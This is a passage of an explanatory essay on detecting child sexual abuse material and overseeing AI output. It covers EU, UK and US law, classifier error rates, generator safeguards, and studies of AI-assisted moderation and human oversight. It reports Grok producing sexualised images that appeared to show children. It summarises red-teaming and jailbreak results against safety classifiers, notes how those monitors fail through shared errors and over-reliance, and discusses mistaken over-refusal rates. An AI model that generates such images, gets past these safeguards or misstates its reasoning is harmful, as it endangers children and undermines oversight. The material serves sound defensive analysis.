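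Unknown material was central to that vote. Parliament rejected automated assessment of it by a single vote, according to Breyer, quoted in a later update to Tsai's *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (2025). In July, most of those voting in Parliament again opposed restoring the exemption. *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (B.T., 2026) reports that they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it at that stage. The Council gave its final approval on 23 July, restoring the exemption until April 2028.

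The European Parliament and Council of the EU's new law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets companies scan but doesn't require them to. It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Its introduction mentions hashing for images and classifiers for text only as examples. The binding articles also cover "material not previously identified" as CSAM, which matching can't find, so they leave room for image classifiers.

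The regulation requires a company to have a person confirm unknown material before reporting it. This is the regulation's most useful safeguard, and American law has no equivalent. But it doesn't cover matches to known material, so it wouldn't stop false reports like Amazon's.

Under the regulation, any provider that scans messages must assess the privacy risks and consult the data-protection authority. If no provider had used the technology on messages in the EU before the regulation took effect, a company that wants to introduce it must then also report how it followed the authority's advice. A messaging service that wanted to adopt a brand-new classifier would probably have to meet all three requirements.

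The regulation calls for companies to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" and correct them without delay, but it sets no numerical limit. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish blog post opposing the scanning plans, reports that companies must publish the "numbers and ratios of errors" for each technology, starting on 1 February 2027. Under the old exemption, Google, Meta and Yubo each calculated such ratios differently. The European Commission now has to provide a standard form, which would help a great deal if it included total flags and confirmed flags for each method, with separate figures for known and new material.

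The regulation also requires companies to tell users how to challenge a removal or a blocked account. They may keep the disputed data for an appeal, but for no longer than 12 months. Someone who learned of an investigation after ten months, as Mark did, would have about two months left to use that evidence.

### Britain and the United States

Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching against known CSAM since March 2025. This recommendation applies to high-risk file-sharing services of any size and many larger services where people might share such images. A company can choose another method if it can show that it meets its legal duties. The codes also recommend an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and human review of an appropriate proportion of matches, but they don't define "appropriate".

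In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that certain services assess whether technology that can find new CSAM is available, accurate, effective and free of bias, and use it if it is. That would be close to a duty to use a classifier, provided a good enough one exists. The Online Safety Act doesn't let Ofcom's codes recommend such technology for private messages.

Ofcom can separately order an individual service to use accredited technology against CSAM, including in private messages. The technology must meet government-approved minimum standards of accuracy. A useful standard would also have to specify the prevalence of CSAM in the material used to measure accuracy.

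The US Take It Down Act of 2025 (separate from NCMEC's service of the same name) instead gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, after the person depicted reports that it was shared without consent. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", and hash matching is enough for that. But if a classmate generates ten different fake nudes of a girl, she may have to report each one.

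The Act protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith, and it doesn't give the person who posted it a right of appeal. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore risks a penalty if it leaves the image up and very little if it takes it down. That seems defensible when the poster loses only one image, but the Act doesn't stop the platform from closing the account as well.

The STOP CSAM Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2025, would let victims sue companies that knowingly or recklessly host or store CSAM. The bill wouldn't require companies to run a classifier, but it might lead to more scanning because a victim's lawyer could argue that ignoring a good classifier was reckless. If the bill put enough pressure on companies to scan, criminal defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf, with the consequences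 for evidence described in the last section.

### The fight over the EU's permanent law

The European Commission proposed a permanent regulation in 2022, and its critics call it "Chat Control". By November 2026 the negotiators disagreed in particular about whose messages companies may search and what they may search for.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes the governments' positions as recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November. At least nine countries want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would let companies look for known and new images, and some for known images only. Parliament wants searches to target specific users, cover only known material and be approved in advance. A judge would give that approval, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

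The Council and the Commission want to make the voluntary exemption permanent. Parliament would end it and have authorities issue compulsory search orders against suspects instead (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). One compromise under discussion would include both. A German digital-rights campaigner called it ridiculous because adding targeted searches to mass scanning doesn't reduce the scanning.

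Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that is uncertain again. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies check messages on people's devices before encrypting them.

The next negotiating session is on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the temporary regulation still allows companies to scan unencrypted messages for new images until April 2028.

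### The case for searching for new images

*Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless the negotiators agree "without delay". The IWF has also called matching against known images effective and privacy-preserving. That is a good defence of hash lists, but the case for classifiers needs other arguments.

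The best argument for scanning for unknown material is that a new photograph may be the only sign that someone is abusing a child now. By the time an image is on a list, someone has already found it, and the abuse may have ended years ago. If companies may look only for known images, a child whose abuser has never shared a listed one has to wait for a tip-off or a seizure of the abuser's devices, or find the courage to tell someone. Limiting searches to existing suspects doesn't help if nobody suspects the abuser.

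A rule that limits scanning to known material could leave a lot undetected. In LinkedIn's small sample from late 2021, 25 of the 31 confirmed items were new, so hash matching alone would have missed them. Generated images add to the problem because each can be new and still show a real, identifiable child.

Supporters can also point out that software rules out almost every file it checks. LinkedIn's reviewers looked at only about one file in 107,000. If a person has to confirm every new image before it is reported, as EU law now requires, an innocent user whose photo is flagged will usually never find out.

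### The case against

To find those 25 new items, LinkedIn's software examined about 320,000 files per item. Opponents object to this even if the software makes no mistakes, because almost all of the people whose files it checks have done nothing to justify a search. The introduction to the temporary regulation partly supports this objection, stating that voluntary detection interferes with the privacy of all users and that any such interference must be necessary and proportionate.

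Reuter reports that Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion is still unlawful when companies do it voluntarily. He wants searches allowed only under a judge's order, against named suspects and for known material, with messages between lawyers and clients protected. Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have also urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning.

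Scanning for new images is more intrusive than matching, even at the same error rate. A match brings up a picture that investigators have already seen, while a classifier picks out private pictures meant only for the sender and recipient. Some will be intimate photos teenagers took of themselves and sent to each other. A classifier can't tell whether the exchange was consensual, so a stranger has to look at the photos. The regulation notes that abuse victims need confidential communication with trusted adults and lawyers, and some victims may say less if they think a company is checking their messages.

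Your view of scanning for unknown material will depend largely on whether you think software invades your privacy when it scores a photo, doesn't flag it and keeps no record of it. If you think it does, scanning harms every user, and greater accuracy won't change that. Otherwise, the harm is mainly to people whose photos reviewers open, and better classifiers can reduce it.

But Parliament could require suspicion and a judge's approval and still let searches use a classifier, instead of also limiting them to known images. Classifiers are far more precise on the accounts of people already under suspicion, as the earlier example of targeted scanning showed. Once a judge has approved a search of one suspect's messages, restricting it to known images protects few innocent people and could leave the newest evidence of abuse undetected.

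## A layered replacement that starts at the image generator

Matching, classifiers and police reports all deal with images that already exist. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can act earlier. It can refuse a request before an image is made, or check the image and block it before the user sees it, so nobody has to find it later.

### Controls at the generator

The developer can start with the training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company removes CSAM from its training data, so that its models don't learn to produce such material, and reports what it confirms. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) describes similar work with hash matching, plus a general filter for sexual imagery on pictures from the web, though Anthropic's models produced only text at the time. Even with clean data, a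 generator can combine concepts it learned separately, as the IWF points out, so it still needs safeguards when people use it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes safeguards at three points. A language model screens each request. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded picture, because an innocent photo and an ordinary editing instruction can together amount to an attempt at abuse. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

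OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. These are the results for sexual content.

| Outcome | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (older) | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blocked | 87.6% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Unsafe image reached the user | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |

The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts in which four, two and one unsafe images got through. Sunburst's fourfold improvement over the older model is therefore a difference of three images, and OpenAI says none of the differences in the last row is statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate on such prompts could be almost 3%.

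Sunburst produced a safe image for 88% of the hateful-content prompts but only 10% of the sexual-content prompts. The blocks stopped nearly all the remaining sexual-content prompts, so protection against sexual images depends heavily on checks that the company runs around the model.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for images of children. Since every prompt in the test was hostile, the test also doesn't show how often the system refuses innocent requests, such as a parent's edit of a beach photo. A wrong refusal denies the user one picture, so under the earlier cost rule a generator can refuse on fairly weak evidence. Banning the user needs much stronger evidence. OpenAI says it reports all uploads of CSAM and requests for it to NCMEC and bans the accounts, so it needs a separate, higher threshold for those steps.

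### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network, X. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit images on the site with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

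The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images. To find those of children, they used software to pick out candidates, then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They counted 101, or 0.5% of the sample, and scaled both counts up to the full 4.6 million.

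Sampling error is small for the larger estimate, at about 30,000 images either way. The estimate of children rests on 101 images, and sampling error gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For the larger estimate, the AI tool's mistakes matter more than sampling error. The researchers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 95%, so both must be at least about 90%. If the tool did equally well on this sample, the true total should lie between about 2.7 and 3.3 million.

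The definition of "sexualised" includes people in underwear or swimwear, though, so the 23,000 images are not a count of CSAM, which the researchers took steps to avoid viewing. They also didn't have the prompts or original pictures, so they couldn't determine how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. But the count probably leaves out some images, because people checked only the images of children that the software had picked out.

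Hash lists would have been almost useless here because the images were new. But Musk's companies ran both the generator and the site, so they could have checked every picture before it appeared. If a check had caught 99% of the sexualised images of children, about 230 would have got through instead of 23,000.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The sample ends before either change, so it doesn't show whether they worked. In April 2024, several large AI companies voluntarily promised to build child safety into their generators, but xAI isn't among those OpenAI (2024) named in its announcement.

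### Testing a model without committing a crime

A developer should look for such failures before releasing a model, but a tester who finds a gap in the safeguards may create an illegal image in the process. OpenAI says US law prohibits *red teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail) with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, says UK law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk.

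The UK has since created a power to let approved organisations test. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers, set conditions, and later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Testers might be AI developers or charities such as the IWF, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that an expert group is meant to prevent leaks and look after the testers' wellbeing.

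This power allows testing but doesn't require developers to submit their models. The IWF wants governments to set clear safety standards, with independent audits before and after release.

For the United States, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" in state law for good-faith safety work, including red teaming, and similar federal protection for tests done with the Justice Department. OpenAI would benefit from that protection, but the legal problem is real. Under a general good-faith defence, offenders could claim to be researchers. Britain largely avoids this by approving testers in advance, though that will probably allow fewer people to test.

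### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A person who runs one on their own computer doesn't send requests to the developer, so the developer can't refuse them, check the images or close an account. The only remaining safeguards are cleaning the training data and any testing before release, and offenders can weaken that protection by training the model further on abuse images.

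IWF analysts report that offenders mainly use such models. Some of their forums ban people who use online services to make CSAM, because those services might identify them. This suggests that monitoring deters committed offenders from using the services but moves some of them to unmonitored tools. Monitoring should do more to stop impulsive users, such as a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate and wouldn't set up a model at home.

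British law addresses this by banning the adapted models themselves. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply something designed for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence wasn't among the provisions that took effect on 29 June 2026. The UK Government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets people who optimise models to create CSAM and won't criminalise AI developers.

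The Act also protects a website that unknowingly stores such a model, provided the site removes it promptly once it finds out. This gives model-sharing sites a reason to act on reports. They could also use hashes of removed models to block exact copies, but that would miss newly adapted models, just as image matching misses new images.

### Provenance marks

Some generated images will always get past these controls, so it would help if each one carried a mark of its origin. OpenAI puts two kinds of mark on images from ChatGPT Images 2.5.

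C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The generator records which tool made the picture, adds a cryptographic hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key and recompute the hash. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. But the record is separate from the picture, and ordinary apps often discard it when they resize or recompress a file.

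SynthID, from Google DeepMind, embeds a watermark in an image by slightly changing its pixels, in a pattern that people can't see but a trained detector can recognise. The pattern can survive resizing and compression that would remove a C2PA record. But detection is statistical, so the detector can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there, whereas a C2PA signature is either valid or not.

A missing mark says very little. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an image is AI-generated, and 30% of generated images carry a mark that survives until someone checks. If you find no mark, the probability falls only to

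(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

For CSAM, the share of synthetic images with a surviving mark is probably much lower than 30%, because offenders prefer downloadable models that may not add one. If the share were 5%, finding no mark would lower the probability that an image is synthetic only from 50% to 49%.

A valid mark is much better evidence that an AI tool made or edited the picture. Like a detector's "AI-made" tag, it doesn't show whether the child is real, so it isn't a reason for police to stop looking for a victim.

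Marks could, however, make reports to NCMEC more accurate. OpenAI's 2026 proposals recommend that companies use three labels for whether material is AI-generated: "confirmed" (or "high confidence"), "suspected" and "unknown". A valid mark could justify "confirmed", and a classifier's estimate could justify "suspected". An image with neither should be labelled "unknown", because an unmarked image may still be AI-generated.

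### Account behaviour and shared signals

A service can also check a user's past behaviour. OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a stable user identifier, limit how fast people can send requests, and watch for banned users who return. With those records, a company can recognise someone who repeatedly rewords a forbidden request, even if each attempt looks ambiguous on its own.

This kind of evidence can greatly strengthen a classifier's flag. On the hypothetical service with 100 million uploads a day, the less accurate classifier raises about 125 false flags for every correct one. Suppose a history of refused requests for CSAM is 100 times as common among people who upload CSAM as among people whose innocent files the classifier flags. For a user with that history, the odds that a flag is correct improve to 100 to 125, a probability of 44%. The factor of 100 is invented, and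 a service would have to measure its own.

One company often sees only part of what an offender does, because someone may contact a child in a game and then move the conversation to a messaging app. Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets companies share signals about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. A signal might be an email address, a username or an image's hash. Each signal is meant as a lead that the receiving company should investigate for itself.

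If companies skip that investigation, one mistake can spread. Suppose Google had shared a signal about Mark, the father who photographed his son's infection, and two other companies had closed his accounts because of it. A fourth company might count three separate findings against him, although all three came from one misjudged set of photos. A shared signal should record who confirmed the violation and how, and the company that sent it should withdraw it everywhere if an appeal succeeds.

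### Putting the layers together

Hash matching should still come first on any service that accepts uploads, because it is fast and relies on judgements people have already made. New Ofcom rules extend it to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

Suppose matching has already removed the known images from the hypothetical service's uploads, and 1,000 new abusive images remain among 100 million files. The classifier flags 800 of them, along with about 100,000 innocent files. A second check then examines only the flagged files, about one upload in 1,000, so it can use a slower, more expensive model. Even if that model costs 100 times as much per file as the classifier, it adds only about 10% to the total cost.

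Assume the second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. Two reviewers with the same accuracy as in the earlier example then look at the remaining flags and must agree.

| After this step | Abusive files | Innocent files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 800 | 100,000 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Second check | 720 | 1,000 | 42% | 72% |
| Two reviewers agree | 583 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 58% |

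The second check cuts the time needed to look at every file once, at 30 seconds each, from 840 hours a day to about 14. But each step that can reject a file also misses some real abuse, and by the end the service has missed 417 of the 1,000 images. Precision doesn't count these misses, so a company that reports only its final precision would appear almost perfect.

Once reviewers confirm a new image, its hash can go on a shared list. Adding a hash needs more care than removing one file, because a wrong entry affects every service that uses the list. With two votes, the hashes of about 36 innocent images a year would go on the list. A third independent vote would reduce that to about one every three years.

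### When two checks make the same mistake

These figures assume that the second check's errors are independent of the classifier's, which is unlikely if both were trained on similar images. For example, both may misclassify a photo of a toddler in the bath for the same reason.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 false flags are hard photos of this kind, and the second check leaves half of them flagged. It still leaves only 1% of the other 90,000, which are ordinary pictures. The total is then 5,900 innocent files (5,000 hard photos and 900 ordinary ones) instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 42% to 11%.

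The service therefore needs to measure how often the second check upholds the first classifier's mistaken flags, rather than rely on the check's advertised false-positive rate. It can do so using flags that reviewers have rejected. The second check should also use different evidence. A second image classifier may wrongly flag the same kinds of bath photos as the first, while a check that considers the conversation or the account's history might not.

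Shared weaknesses also matter if a service runs two classifiers and investigates anything either one flags. OpenAI's classifier missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as Black. If a second classifier had the same miss rate but its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the two together would miss only about 15%. If it missed exactly the same images, they would still miss 38.7%, and adding the second classifier would not protect any more of these children.

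### Matching the action to the evidence

A service can slow an upload, hide it, suspend the account or report the user, depending on how strong the evidence is. The next table gives the chance that the evidence is right at each step, first with independent errors and then with the 10,000 hard photos. In the last column, each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the hard photos that remain.

| Evidence | Action | Independent errors | With hard photos |
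|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flag | Slow the upload while the second check runs | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Second check agrees | Hide the file until a person looks at it | 42% | 11% |
| One reviewer confirms | Suspend the account but keep its data | 98% | 56% |
| Second reviewer confirms | Report the user | over 99.9% | 92% |

Slowing an upload for a few seconds does little harm and would affect only about one upload in 1,000. Hiding a file is barely justified at 11%, since the earlier rule set the threshold for blocking at 10%. A suspension at 56% is reasonable only if the company restores accounts quickly after a mistake. Reporting at 92% falls short of the 99% in the earlier example and would put about 50 innocent people a day in police files. For photos that might be medical or from family life, reviewers should consider the surrounding messages before they confirm anything.

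According to the UK Government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), new laws will make platforms remove users as soon as they share CSAM. That is reasonable once a person has confirmed the image. If the hypothetical service removed users after every classifier flag, it would remove about 100,000 innocent users a day, assuming one flag each.

American companies must also report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible, so the second reviewer should look at a confirmed image promptly. If the two reviewers disagree, the company can ask a specialist to decide.

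### Measuring what the layers miss

The rates above are invented, and they help a real service only if it can measure its own. The service can easily count how many flags reviewers reject, but finding the abuse that the system missed is much harder.

People would have to check a very large random sample of unflagged files to estimate how many abusive ones the classifier misses. On the hypothetical service, it misses 200 among nearly 100 million, or one in 500,000. Reviewers would have to open about 5 million files to find ten of them, which would take more than 40,000 hours. Almost all of the files they opened would be innocent, and many would be private.

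It is much easier to sample the files that the classifier flagged and the second check rejected. These contain 80 abusive files among about 99,000, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about eight and would take 83 hours to review. If reviewers found 40 instead, the company would know that the second check was rejecting far more abusive files than expected. This sample doesn't measure what the first classifier missed, though.

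The company can estimate its classifier's recall using images that someone else discovered. Suppose police and hotlines add 50 images to a hash list, and the company finds that it already held copies of them all. If its classifier had flagged 40 of those copies before the images were listed, its recall on them was 80%. The company can learn this without anyone looking through more private photos. This estimate is far better than none, but it will be too high if police and hotlines tend to find the same obvious images that classifiers do.

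Companies should publish these results, broken down by age, skin tone and whether the image is generated, and let outsiders check how they produced them. François and colleagues suggest that NCMEC or the IWF could keep a secure collection of verified images and run developers' classifiers on it. Developers would receive their scores but never the images. The organisation running the tests would need to add new images regularly and limit how often each developer could submit a classifier, or developers might gradually tune their classifiers to the test.

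ROOST has begun its own research into how accurate these tools are. Its review software now shows a model card for every outside classifier and leaves fields blank where the developer has disclosed nothing.

François and colleagues answer the common objection that publishing weaknesses would help offenders avoid detection. They say that security experts no longer rely on secrecy alone, because attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that several layers of defence work better. They are right about overall results. An offender learns little of use from a recall of 61% for one group of children, while a service that knows the figure can send more images of that group to reviewers. However, exact thresholds and examples of missed images are more sensitive, so a company could show those only to auditors.

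Companies also worry about being sued. If a company publishes a low recall figure, a victim's lawyer could cite it as proof that the company knew its system was failing. A company that never measures recall avoids creating that evidence, so companies have a reason not to measure it. The law could remove that reason by protecting companies that test in good faith and fix what they find. OpenAI's proposed safe harbour would cover safety research but wouldn't excuse negligence or recklessness. That limit is important because a company that measured a serious gap and ignored it for years shouldn't be able to use its own tests as a defence.

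The law on possession also bars most outside testers from handling CSAM, but auditors can check a lot without seeing any images. They can compare the number of files entering and leaving each layer, count the reports a company later withdrew, and measure how long wrongly suspended users waited to get their accounts back. To test recall, they could submit the company's classifier for testing on a secure collection instead of building their own. Once ministers authorise them, testers in Britain could do the same job for image generators.

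## What this implies for oversight of new AI outputs

A chatbot that answers millions of questions a day poses the same problem as an image generator. Its developer can keep a list of harmful or false answers people have already found, but the next bad answer will probably be worded differently, so it won't be on the list. There are far too many answers for people to read, so an automated system has to judge each new one by its content.

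Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, and look for methods that let limited human judgement supervise more AI output, or harder AI output, than people could check unaided. Volume and difficulty are separate problems, and CSAM detection mostly has the first, because a trained reviewer who opens an image can usually tell whether it shows abuse. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) focuses on difficulty, and describes scalable oversight as a way for evaluators to verify models more capable than themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for this instead, since "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs.

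### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers deal mainly with volume. They check what users ask a Claude model and what it answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

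A language model then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples to add variety. The developers mix in ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the result. If a new threat appears, they edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

The allowed categories are there to limit wrong refusals. Without them, a classifier might treat any question about chemicals as dangerous, much as a CSAM classifier might flag any photo of a toddler in the bath. (A CSAM developer can't copy the whole method, because generating the harmful examples would be a crime.)

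In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards when the classifiers were running, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing power and made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of real requests.

### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier check

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the computing cost by layering the checks, much like the image pipeline in the last section. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of exchanges, then

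average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The researchers tried two kinds of first check. One was a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second check. The other was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers Claude already computes while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. Here is the formula with c₂ set to 1.

| First check | c₁ | Share passed on (e) | Average cost |
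|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Linear probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The probe cuts the system's compute about eightfold, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Their headline figure of a 40-fold saving compares the final system with a single large classifier, but a newer version of that classifier accounts for about a threefold reduction by itself.

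The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about seven eighths less than the 0.38% from 2025 that the paper uses for comparison. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, at just under 0.04%.

The 0.05% refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. Suppose one request in 100,000 is for help with a weapon. The system would refuse 50 requests in every 100,000, and at most one refusal would be right, so at least 98% would be mistakes. As with image generators, that may be accurate enough for refusing a request but not for banning the user.

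The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so averaging the probe's and classifier's scores caught more than either did alone. A second check on images needs this kind of independence. However, only the company running the generator has the internal numbers that such a probe uses, so a photo service that receives a finished picture can't run one.

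People paid to break the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably more robust, but this comparison alone doesn't prove it.

### Models that read the rules

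A conventional moderation classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, not from the rules themselves, so changing its behaviour takes more examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier with 13 fixed categories. To reduce bias in how an earlier version judged hateful text, the company added 69,000 curated synthetic examples.

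OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models from October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum that wants to flag discussions of cheating can write a rule and apply it the same day. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, or when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool to launch products under strict rules, and adjusts those rules as it learns more about the risks.

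A classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still, according to OpenAI, do better than a model that reads a policy, and it is also much faster. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its internal tool reviews, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of all computing in some launches. A policy-reading model therefore makes most sense as a second check, or as a stopgap while developers collect examples. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) combines both roles in one model, with a fast mode that filters everything and a slower mode that applies a custom policy and names the categories that the content violates.

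OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model's accuracy as 46.3% when it had to apply several policies at once. This understates its accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong verdict made the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% on each. The report also warns that the model's stated reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the rule.

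### Does editing the rule change the verdict?

Editing a rule is useful only if the verdicts change with it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, making "safe" the correct verdict. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. Merely reordering the rules cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

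Models that moderate images have the same weakness. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 265 images with several policies. For example, one policy might allow nudity in a medical setting while another bans it everywhere. Their score, out of 100, gives credit only when a model handles the change from one policy to another correctly. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51, and a small model that the researchers trained on matched pairs of policies scored 72. Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, judged the image and largely ignored the policy, so it scored less than 2 even though about half of its individual verdicts were right.

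Newer models may do better, and a service can easily test this before it relies on an edited rule. It can run the same borderline items under the old and new wording and count how many verdicts change when they should.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample, the best model achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.60 when given Bluesky's rules and 0.59 when given past decisions instead. Using past decisions cost nearly three times as much. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it missed almost nine in ten harmful posts. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful, so all these scores are rough.

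Specialised safety models did worse. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that its small classifier, also called Shieldstral, had an F1 score of 91.3% on its makers' own test of custom criteria. But the classifier flagged 34% of random Bluesky posts, and only 7% of those flags were right. In *AdaGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.5 overall, and a general-purpose model with no moderation training scored 90.3. A developer shouldn't assume that a specialised safety model will moderate better than a general-purpose one.

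### Does AI help people judge AI?

People will still need to decide some cases, and an AI assistant might help them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not, and people did the same. The researchers then compared both sets of ratings with labels from more careful human raters.

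| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, except for the 280 sentences it was least sure of, which people judged | 89.3% |
| The same, but people could see the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Combining the two worked because the AI was only 60.5% accurate on those 280 sentences, while people were 71.3% accurate.

Raters' accuracy depended heavily on what the assistant showed them. Without help, individual raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, and 61.5% of the time where it was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations raised the first figure to 79.3% and did not lower the second. When the AI also gave its reasoning and verdict, raters reached about 86% on the sentences it got right, but they deferred to it on the ones it got wrong and did significantly worse than unaided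 raters.

The evidence may not account for all of the last two points in the table, because the raters who saw it took part later and some had already practised. When experienced raters later worked without help, the combined system reached 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much less benefit from combining people and AI on a wider range of problems. They collected answers from more than 420 people on 1,886 questions, including expert science questions and tests of spotting deception. On the questions used for the comparison, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The study was too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance.

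The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could have raised the AI's accuracy by only 8.9 percentage points. The AI's confidence didn't identify those questions well, and on the deception tasks it did no better than chance.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong wasn't statistically significant. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the DeepMind result is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because here people's accuracy didn't fall when the AI was wrong, though it didn't clearly improve either.

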